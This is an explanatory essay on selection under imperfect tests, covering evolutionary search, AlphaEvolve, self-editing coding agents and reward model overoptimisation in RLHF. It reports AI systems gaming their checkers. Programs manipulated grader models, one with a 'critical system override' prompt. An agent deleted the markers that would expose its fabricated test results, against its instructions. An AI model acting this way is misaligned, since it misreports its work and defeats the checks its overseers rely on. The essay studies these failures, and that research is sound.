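Natural selection is also not directed at what people might want. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even in an environment that rewards clever behaviour, the drawbacks of more intelligence, such as a greater need for energy or slower maturation, may outweigh its benefits. If most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest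 between immune systems and parasites.

Biologists also disagree about how much selection contributed to the growth of complexity. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a growing but controversial view that complexity builds up mainly as a passive result of random change, and that strong selection can hold it back by removing every departure from what already works. On this view, making programs compete harder to survive might make them less likely to develop anything new.

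### Rivals as a rising yardstick

Designers can keep a test from becoming too easy by using other candidates as the test. In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on how it does against others that are also evolving. In self-play, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In both, the opponents can improve along with the candidates without anyone having to write harder questions.

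The logistic formula for exam questions also gives the chance of winning a game if the opponent's strength replaces the question's difficulty. An engine with strength 8 beats an opponent with strength 2 in 99.75% of games. If the engine improves to 9, it wins 99.91%, and testers would need many thousands of games to notice the difference. Against an opponent with strength 8, the same improvement raises its share of wins from 50% to 73%, which testers would notice within a few dozen games.

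This works only while the opponents are fairly evenly matched. Lehman and Stanley note that coevolution has had several impressive successes but commonly fails in one of several ways. For example, one side may get so far ahead that the two no longer affect each other's evolution. If a predator catches everything, slightly faster prey die as surely as slower prey. The predator has again reached the ceiling of the scale and the prey are stuck at the bottom, so selection can't favour improvements in either.

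The candidates may also settle into a mediocre stable state or cycle through the same strategies. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A population of A gives way to C, then B, then A again, so it returns to where it began even though each new champion beat the last. Testers can't detect this from the share of wins, because evenly matched players win about half their games whether they are all improving or all standing still. They can detect it by keeping old champions and playing new ones against all of them. Rating systems for AI models also rely on comparisons between rivals.

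Competition rewards whatever wins, which may not be what designers mean by playing well. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. According to Lehman and colleagues, one entrant evolved a neural network that opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the network won many games by forfeit. The contest put no limit on measurable skill that mattered here, but it favoured skill at crashing other programs over skill at the game. Similarly, an aggressive hen can outdo its cage mates by making them do worse.

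Competition also has to involve the trait that people want. The rules of chess determine who won, but medical advice has no such rules, so a judge may have to decide which of two systems gave better advice. Selection is then limited again by what the judge can assess.

### Searching for what is new

Selection can go wrong even when the score measures progress accurately in one sense. Lehman and Stanley studied deception, where following the score leads away from the solution. For example, someone with a finger stuck in each end of a woven finger trap must push their fingers together to escape, but a rule that rewards the distance between the fingers would never favour pushing.

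Their answer was novelty search, which rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour and ignores the goal. For each candidate *x*, the program finds the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past ones, and averages their distances from *x*:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those similar behaviours. A high ρ means few candidates have behaved similarly, so the candidate is more likely to breed. If its behaviour is new enough, it also enters the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found.

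Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. An evolving neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The fitness function rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, even if a wall lay in between. Novelty search compared robots only by where they finished. A third version selected robots at random. All three used the same method for changing the networks. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot on the right route had to move through areas with much lower fitness.

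| Maze | Novelty search: runs that solved it | Fitness function | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

The fitness function took about 56,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, and novelty search took about 18,000. In the hard maze, the fitness function did no better than random selection. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search produced simulated two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those bred for walking.

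The last row of the table shows how much the method depends on its setting. With the outer walls in place, a robot could finish in only a limited number of places, one of which was the goal. Without them, a robot could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering around outside, without learning anything about the maze. Neither method was much use there, and the difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 is not statistically significant.

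In the successful experiment, people still chose finishing position as the behaviour to compare and checked whether each robot had reached the goal. Novelty search removes the goal from selection, but someone has to recognise a solution when it appears. If the testers couldn't detect an ability, novelty search might produce it and then replace it with something newer.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measuring closeness to a goal gives less useful guidance the more ambitious the goal is. Kenneth Stanley's work with Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, offers an example. Visitors had bred an image of a skull from ancestors that looked nothing like one. When a fitness function instead rewarded likeness to that skull, the typical best results were still terrible after 30,000 generations, according to workshop slides by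 Stanley. The visitors had kept the intermediate pictures because they found them interesting for other reasons.

The comparison somewhat favours the visitors, because Stanley chose as the target a skull they had already made without intending to. They might have done just as badly if he had named the target in advance. The comparison does show that people can preserve useful steps that a fixed rule would discard. They can also reject an absurd result that a rule accepts, as the geologist did. But their selection is limited by what they can recognise, and they favour whatever they find attractive or impressive.

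### The argument from natural evolution

The most ambitious argument for doing without a test is that natural selection produced human intelligence although nobody measured our ancestors' intelligence or chose the cleverest to breed. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses a similar point to argue that people can build very capable AI without understanding intelligence. It adds that gradient descent has already produced much of the field's progress without such understanding.

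Gradient descent can improve an ability that nobody understands, but it needs a score at every step. Intelligence evolved without a tester to measure it because it affected how many descendants individuals left, whenever cleverer ones found more food or raised more children. Once an ability exceeds a test's ceiling, further gains no longer affect the score, so the history of life gives no reason to expect that selecting by that score will keep increasing the ability.

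#### What the search would cost

Even where the connection exists, repeating natural evolution on a computer might be far too expensive. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate by counting only nervous systems. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴. Adding other animals brings the total to around 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating them through a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. (The steps they give seem to put the lower figure nearer 10³⁴.)

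The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that computing power had been growing tenfold every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would close only about 15 orders of magnitude of the gap. Computers have become much faster since then, but the gap is still enormous.

Engineers could avoid nature's wasteful methods by skipping the evolution of cells, preventing mutations that always kill, and selecting directly for intelligence with increasingly difficult tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. But intelligence tests are limited by what the testers can measure. The more a designer saves by replacing survival with tests, the weaker the evidence from natural evolution that the process will work, because nature never relied on tests that could reach a ceiling.

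#### Whether humans were lucky

Another reply is that the evolution of intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asks how likely this was would live on a planet where it happened. This is an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about what to infer from this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of a relevant kind. If the relevant observers are evolved intelligent beings, all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens, so the observation isn't evidence of whether it was easy. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence also favours theories on which more observers exist. This makes easy evolution vastly more probable, since easy evolution would produce vastly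 more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

Those who reject the self-indication assumption can look for evidence undistorted by luck, such as intelligence that evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are also highly intelligent, and their lines separated from the human line long before humans appeared. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system did not require extraordinary luck. It does not show whether such luck was needed for the earliest nervous systems or for the last stretch to human intelligence, which only one line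 is known to have completed.

The timing of human evolution gives separate evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required, where a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If intelligence needed *n* such steps in sequence, and all of them were finished within that period, the chance that they were finished within the first fraction *f* of it is about *fⁿ*. Humans appeared after roughly 80% of the period, with about 1.1 billion years left. With seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With 20, about 1% would have. So there were probably not many hard steps, though even one could have been almost impossibly hard.

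Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not defeat it. Their evidence supports the view that search can produce intelligence, but it is much less informative about whether people could produce it with few resources, or would recognise it if they did.

#### Who chooses the goals

Even if the search were feasible and intelligence easy to evolve, designers would not have chosen the resulting system's inclinations. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and many people now use their intelligence to avoid having children. Shulman and Bostrom remark that evolution was not aiming at intelligence, and this is also true of every other trait it produced. The system would have whatever preferences or habits happened to help survival, along with its intelligence.

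People could try to remove the candidates whose behaviour they disliked. Ofria did this with programs far simpler than any modern AI system, and they evolved ways around two versions of his test. His third check worked because he could count copies in the normal environment. Designers who wanted honest research advice would have nothing so simple to count, and if they mistakenly trusted a check, it would favour systems that merely passed it.

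### Who decides which candidates survive

Novelty search aside, the methods differ mainly in what takes the place of a perfect measure of the trait.

| Method | Who sets the criterion | Whether it has a ceiling | What else it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | Designers, who write a rule in advance | Yes, where more of the trait stops raising the score | Loopholes in the rule and errors in the simulator |
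| Selection by human eye | The person who chooses, with no written rule | Yes, at the limit of what that person can recognise | Whatever attracts or impresses the chooser |
| Competition | Whoever writes the rules of the contest, with the rivals setting the standard | Not while rivals are evenly matched, but it returns when one side always wins | Tricks that beat particular rivals, and harm to rivals |
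| Bare survival | Nobody | No tester's ceiling, but a trait stops mattering once more of it leaves no more offspring | Anything that helps a candidate copy itself, including ways past the designers' checks |

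## Evolutionary search with language models and automatic checkers

A fitness function usually has a ceiling because the people who write it can only score what they know how to measure. Some problems are exceptions. Mathematicians may not know how to find a better arrangement of points or tiles, but can still write a short program that measures exactly how good any given arrangement is. Several research groups now use evolutionary search on such problems, with a language model making the changes that older systems made at random.

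### How the loop works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe how it works and what it achieved on 67 mathematical problems. One of their examples is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The search would go like this:

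1. A user supplies a simple program that draws such a graph, and a checker that counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for every triangle or four-line loop.
2. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better programs to a language model, along with the user's advice, and the model writes altered versions.
3. The checker runs each new program within a fixed time limit and scores its graph.
4. The high scorers become the parents of the next programs, and the cycle repeats.

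A language model's changes mostly follow the logic of the code, unlike random mutations. Searching among programs also favours regular structures, because short programs can describe them. The best graph in this example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is one such structure.

However, calling a language model takes far longer than scoring a graph, so Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for a graph instead of drawing one. Each program gets, for example, 100 seconds to improve on the best graph found so far, and its score is that of the best graph it finds. A single call to the language model can lead to millions of quick checks. When the researchers wanted a rule that works for every size of a problem, they instead scored each program on a range of sizes.

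A less capable language model was sometimes the better choice. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. Runs that occasionally used a weaker model sometimes did better than runs that used only the strongest, perhaps because the weaker one added variety. But on a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

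### Finding an answer and checking one

Fifty points allow 1,225 possible lines and therefore 2¹²²⁵ graphs, or about 10³⁶⁹, which is far too many to search. To check one graph, a program goes through the 1,225 pairs of points and confirms that no two joined points share a neighbour and that no two points have more than one neighbour in common. This takes a fraction of a second and no mathematical insight. The check works equally well on graphs better than any people have found, so it can measure improvement all the way up to the best possible graph.

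AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, beat it on several and fell short of it on others. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They acknowledge that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements by conventional methods. AlphaEvolve always did much better with advice from an expert in the problem than from someone else. The results show that selection can beat the best human result when a checker can measure the improvement, but they don't show a system working far beyond its users' understanding.

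A checker also has to reward partial progress. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, counting the touching cylinders gives the same score to a near miss and a hopeless arrangement. Scoring the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. Distance is a proxy for contact, but a fairly harmless one, since anyone can test the final arrangement for contact.

### What an exact check certifies

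An exact checker guarantees that an object has a specified property, but not that the object is the best possible. For example, Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses 4,048 tiles, and the minimum is 2,112. A checker can confirm that a tiling with 2,112 tiles is valid, but no number of valid tilings proves that 2,111 would be too few. That proof is the harder part of the problem, and AlphaEvolve cannot produce it.

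Checking some cases also doesn't ensure good results on the others. The researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for grids of every size *n*, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. It found the best tiling for those sizes, but its performance on other sizes was inconsistent.

Someone has to prove a claim about infinitely many cases, and someone has to check the proof. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this with finite-field Kakeya sets. These sets lie in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime and arithmetic wraps around at *p*. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For any one prime, a program can confirm that the set contains the required lines and count its points. With *p* = 101, the three-dimensional space has 1,030,301 points, and one of AlphaEvolve's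 constructions uses 266,501 of them.

In three dimensions, a reasoning system called Deep Think derived exact formulas for the sizes of the sets. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one formula was

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

The researchers compared the formulas with the actual counts for several primes. In one case they also used another system, AlphaProof, to turn Deep Think's argument into a formal proof that the proof assistant Lean could check.

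Neither safeguard worked in four dimensions. Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, with an error that grows like *p*^1.5, so the researchers had no exact number to compare with the counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, which needed every step to rest on results already in Lean's library. The researchers checked it by hand and did the same in five dimensions.

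AlphaEvolve's score worked equally well in all these dimensions, because it only had to count points for particular primes. But it became harder to establish what the winning program had found. If the researchers had also found the proofs too difficult, they would have had a construction that worked for every prime they tried, without knowing whether it works for all primes.

The score also doesn't measure whether a result matters. The new Kakeya sets matched the best known sizes in their two largest terms and improved only smaller terms, which earlier work had not focused on. In four dimensions, the construction was close to one already published.

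A lower-scoring construction can be more valuable than a higher-scoring one. For Nikodym sets, a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated three-dimensional construction that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one, which one of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, described in a separate paper. Much of the first construction's value came from the idea it gave the researchers, and its score didn't measure that.

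### Gaps in the checker

These guarantees depend on the checker testing the whole property. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some of these faults arose because the checker tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests it at whole numbers. The function cos(2π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. More test points would catch this function, but one that oscillates faster could still pass. But if the slope is never steeper than *L* and the test points are a distance *h* apart, a value of at least *Lh*/2 at every test point guarantees that the function is never negative.

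Such guarantees take extra work and may lower the score. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with bends. Standard geometry software was too slow, and its rounding errors built up over thousands of steps. The researchers instead verified which points stayed inside the corridor throughout, and used them to calculate how much of the solid must have stayed inside too. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa as 1.84, but can guarantee only 1.81.

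### When the grader is a language model

Some tasks have no exact checker, and Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which a language model helped determine the score. In one, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It gained 1,000 units for each correct answer, and lost 1 unit for seeing a value of the function or 10 for putting a simple question to a language model that had access to the function. The researchers instructed this model never to reveal the function, but the evolved programs eventually worded their questions so that it sometimes did. For example, when a program asked whether a function was periodic, the model began its answer by stating the function, 1/(*x* + 6). After that, the best programs just got better at extracting the formula quickly.

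Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" stopped this leak, but its answers were often wrong. The researchers had chosen a very cheap model because scoring one program took hundreds of calls. Other evolutionary searches also need a huge number of scores, so researchers are likely to be drawn to the cheapest grader, which may also be the easiest to fool.

The other game was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. Three cheap language models played the guards, and a program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. The program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Choosing at random would earn $70 on average.

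Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110. It uses questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether the prize is behind Door A, would you say yes?", which make even a liar give the right answer. But the guards did not follow such questions reliably, and the strategy averaged only $83. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs told the guards that a system error had occurred and that they must temporarily act as the truthful one, which earned $103. A more forceful version, which announced a "critical system override", earned the full $110.

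If the guards kept to the rules, the original strategy would still win every time, but the final one would not, because the liar would ignore the announcement and lie. Selection had replaced a correct solution with an incorrect one because it scored higher. Someone who saw only the scores rise from $83 to $110 would have mistaken this for steady progress.

### Agents that edit their own code

A checker is also unreliable if a candidate can alter the evidence it uses. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. Each agent produced offspring by editing its own code, which changed the tools and instructions around the language model but not the model itself. The system kept every offspring that could still edit code, and favoured parents that scored well and had few offspring so far.

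Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. SWE-bench Verified was later found to contain faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. This is plausible, since both abilities involve writing code, but the benchmark doesn't directly measure self-improvement.

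In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix the language model's habit of sometimes making up test results and claiming to have run the tests. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool. The checker then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points.

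One descendant, number 96, scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its lineage had improved the detection of made-up results and tried removing them from the output. Number 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it still made up results. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker could not detect the made-up results.

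The checker correctly reported no markers. It failed because the agent controlled whether markers existed, much as GenProg's programs could delete the files that held the correct output. Recording tool use outside the code that the agent could edit would have closed this particular loophole.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. In older digital evolution, hiding the fitness function would have made no difference, because random mutations don't depend on its code. A language model, however, can read a checker and write a change aimed at its gaps. Hiding the checker evidently helps, but agent 114 got past one it could not see. It still had access to its own code, which contained the markers.

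This system relied on agents getting better at improving themselves as they got better at a task. In *Hyperagents*, which describes its successor, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent could get better at writing poetry without getting better at editing its own code, so they let agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. The new system's gains in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots carried over to held-out tasks, which suggests that the agents had not merely adapted to the tasks used for selection. But people still decided how the system was evaluated, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

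### Whether the gains survive a fairer comparison

A high score at the end of a search may reflect a good method, many attempts or a flaw in the checker. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds each. Researchers in this field usually report one to three runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places cheaply, the method that ranked last with a single run ranked first when each method was judged by the best of its 40 runs.

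The most dramatic result came from scheduling database transactions. Each test had three workloads of 100 transactions, and the score was 1,000,000/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the time the schedules take. The best program that scheduled every transaction took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. The checker didn't test for missing transactions, so another program took 46 units and scored 21,277 by scheduling one transaction from each workload and omitting the other 297.

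Only two of that method's 40 runs ended with this trick, so a researcher who did one run would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who did three runs about 15%. A longer search finds both better programs and more of the checker's flaws, as one would expect if rare candidates have very large scoring errors.

In a follow-up, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined what each scorer would accept. They checked the best program from each run directly:

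| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program had this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with as few as 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstated their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (sharing out work between servers) | Servers that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
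| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Only the two mathematical tasks, the last two in the table, had scorers that fully checked the output. Once a flaw existed, selection could spread it quickly. In the worst scheduling run, more than a third of all candidates had the fraudulent score.

The follow-up also compared evolution with asking the language model for many separate programs and keeping the best. Earlier comparisons usually gave both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes previous programs, so each attempt uses about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Oved and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same number of tokens. They also removed the programs that cheated.

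Evolution then did at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it did 23% to 28% better. The goal in this problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution's biggest apparent advantage, a score 5.06 times as high on transaction scheduling, shrank to 1.02 times.

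These figures probably understate what evolution can do, because its scores were still rising when the comparison ended, while those from separate sampling had nearly levelled off. The figures also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on the three computing tasks was 30%. Oved and colleagues therefore show that many reported margins are inflated, but they do not establish how large evolution's advantage is.

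None of this casts doubt on a record that an exact checker has confirmed. A valid set of points that beats the old one is still better however many attempts it took to find. The optimiser's curse arises only when scores contain errors, and an exact score has none. A fair comparison matters for claims about the method, such as the claim that evolution found the set more efficiently than sampling would have.

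When scores depend partly on luck, a search can select designs that were merely lucky. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyber attacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs. Each probe starts its training from random numbers, and some starting points happen to do better on a particular test. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in the optimised score came partly from selecting lucky starting points. The improvement on held-out tests was smaller. They reduced the problem by training each design from several starting points before scoring it.

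The search still helped. The weighted error on held-out tests fell from 3.53% for the original design to 2.53%, about level with the best designs that people had made. But the benefit was uneven:

| Attacks that the probe missed | Original design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in very long prompts | 88% | 5% |
| Attacks disguised with known tricks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten as stories | 43% | 28% |

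Only attacks in long prompts counted towards the score during the search. The probe got better at detecting one of the two kinds that didn't count and worse at detecting the other. Detection rates also depend on how readily each probe raises an alarm, so the search may not have caused all of the changes.

Kramár and colleagues advise tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise. They typically began with a small run, investigated why the held-out results lagged behind the optimised score, changed the set-up and ran a longer search. This is sensible, but it gradually makes the held-out test less independent, because its results influence which set-up the researchers use next. This influence is much weaker than that of a score used to select among thousands of candidates, but researchers who repeat the cycle many times will eventually need a new test.

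## Training against human judges and learned reward models

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sensible, so developers train language models on what people think of their answers. Because training requires far more scores than people could supply, developers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The resulting score can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what the judges would say, or because the judges themselves are wrong about which answers are good.

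### How preferences become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges usually see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and converts the difference into a predicted choice with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic formula used for exam questions and games, with rewards in place of abilities. If A's reward is two points higher than B's, the reward model predicts that judges will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

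A learned reward model reduces everything the judges cared about, such as truth, tone and safety, to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that very different answers, such as a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument, can then get the same reward.

Developers next train the language model to increase

average reward − c × KL

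Here *c* sets the size of a penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model:

KL = sum over all answers *y* of π(y) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The starting model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(y), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y). Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time. If the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it always gives the first one, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

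The KL penalty is used because the reward model learned from answers like those the starting model writes, and its scores are less reliable for other kinds of answer. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors, because a few answers with enormous errors can raise the average reward while barely increasing the KL divergence.

A simpler method, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers, and the one that the reward model scores highest is used. The divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly, from 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers to 10 for the best of 60,000.

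### The gold score rises and then falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured how the quality of answers changes as optimisation raises the reward. Having people rate answers throughout would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead. They called this the gold model and defined its score as the true quality of an answer.

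The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, by best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores its answers received from the smaller model and the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

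With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2βd. The peak is therefore at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values:

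| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The fall is much slower than the rise, at least when measured by the number of answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The researchers note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

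The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance, and training them on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The KL penalty had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers suspect that this depends on the training settings.

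Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model did not exploit the reward model's errors noticeably sooner: gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was about the same. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only two sizes, both small by present standards.

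### What the gold model leaves out

The gold score is correct by definition, so this experiment measures how well the reward model approximates its judge, but not how well the judge approximates what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned only to look as if it were doing so.

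One question from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the difference. The right answer is a sponge.

| Answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

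Choosing from 100 answers instead of 10 replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and the gold score falls, as it should. But the gold model scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so the experiment treats the last answer as the best of the four, although most people would prefer the sponge answer. Averaging the curves over many questions reduces the noise in single scores, but it does not remove a mistake that the gold model makes consistently.

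The gold model and the smaller models were also built the same way, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. An answer that exploits a shared error would score as a real improvement in the experiment. With human judges, the true decline might therefore start earlier than in these curves.

A common remedy, collecting fresh labels during training and updating the reward model, has the same limitation. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, dividing the training into *k* stages raises the final gold score by βd ln *k*. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, a single update halfway would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. But the fresh labels come from the same judges, so they correct the reward model's errors in predicting the judges' labels but not the judges' own mistakes.

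### Larger tests of the curve

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published a larger version of the 2022 experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They wanted to know how the highest achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, which the earlier experiment had not established. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests.

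Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the best of *m* normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln *m*) above average. Whichever limit is smaller applies. If *K* is well below the logarithm, the developers could gain more by optimising harder. If it is well above, they risk optimising against the proxy's errors.

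The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit to √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. A fit to ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish very steeply. On the fitted curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to about 1.2 billion improves the peak by the same amount as going from 600 to 300,000.

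The theory also gives a rule of thumb that the KL budget should grow with ln *M*, so doubling the data justifies choosing from about twice as many answers.

However, the theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and raising such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models give worse estimates. Aouad and colleagues also did not use human labels or train a language model against their proxies, leaving both for future work.

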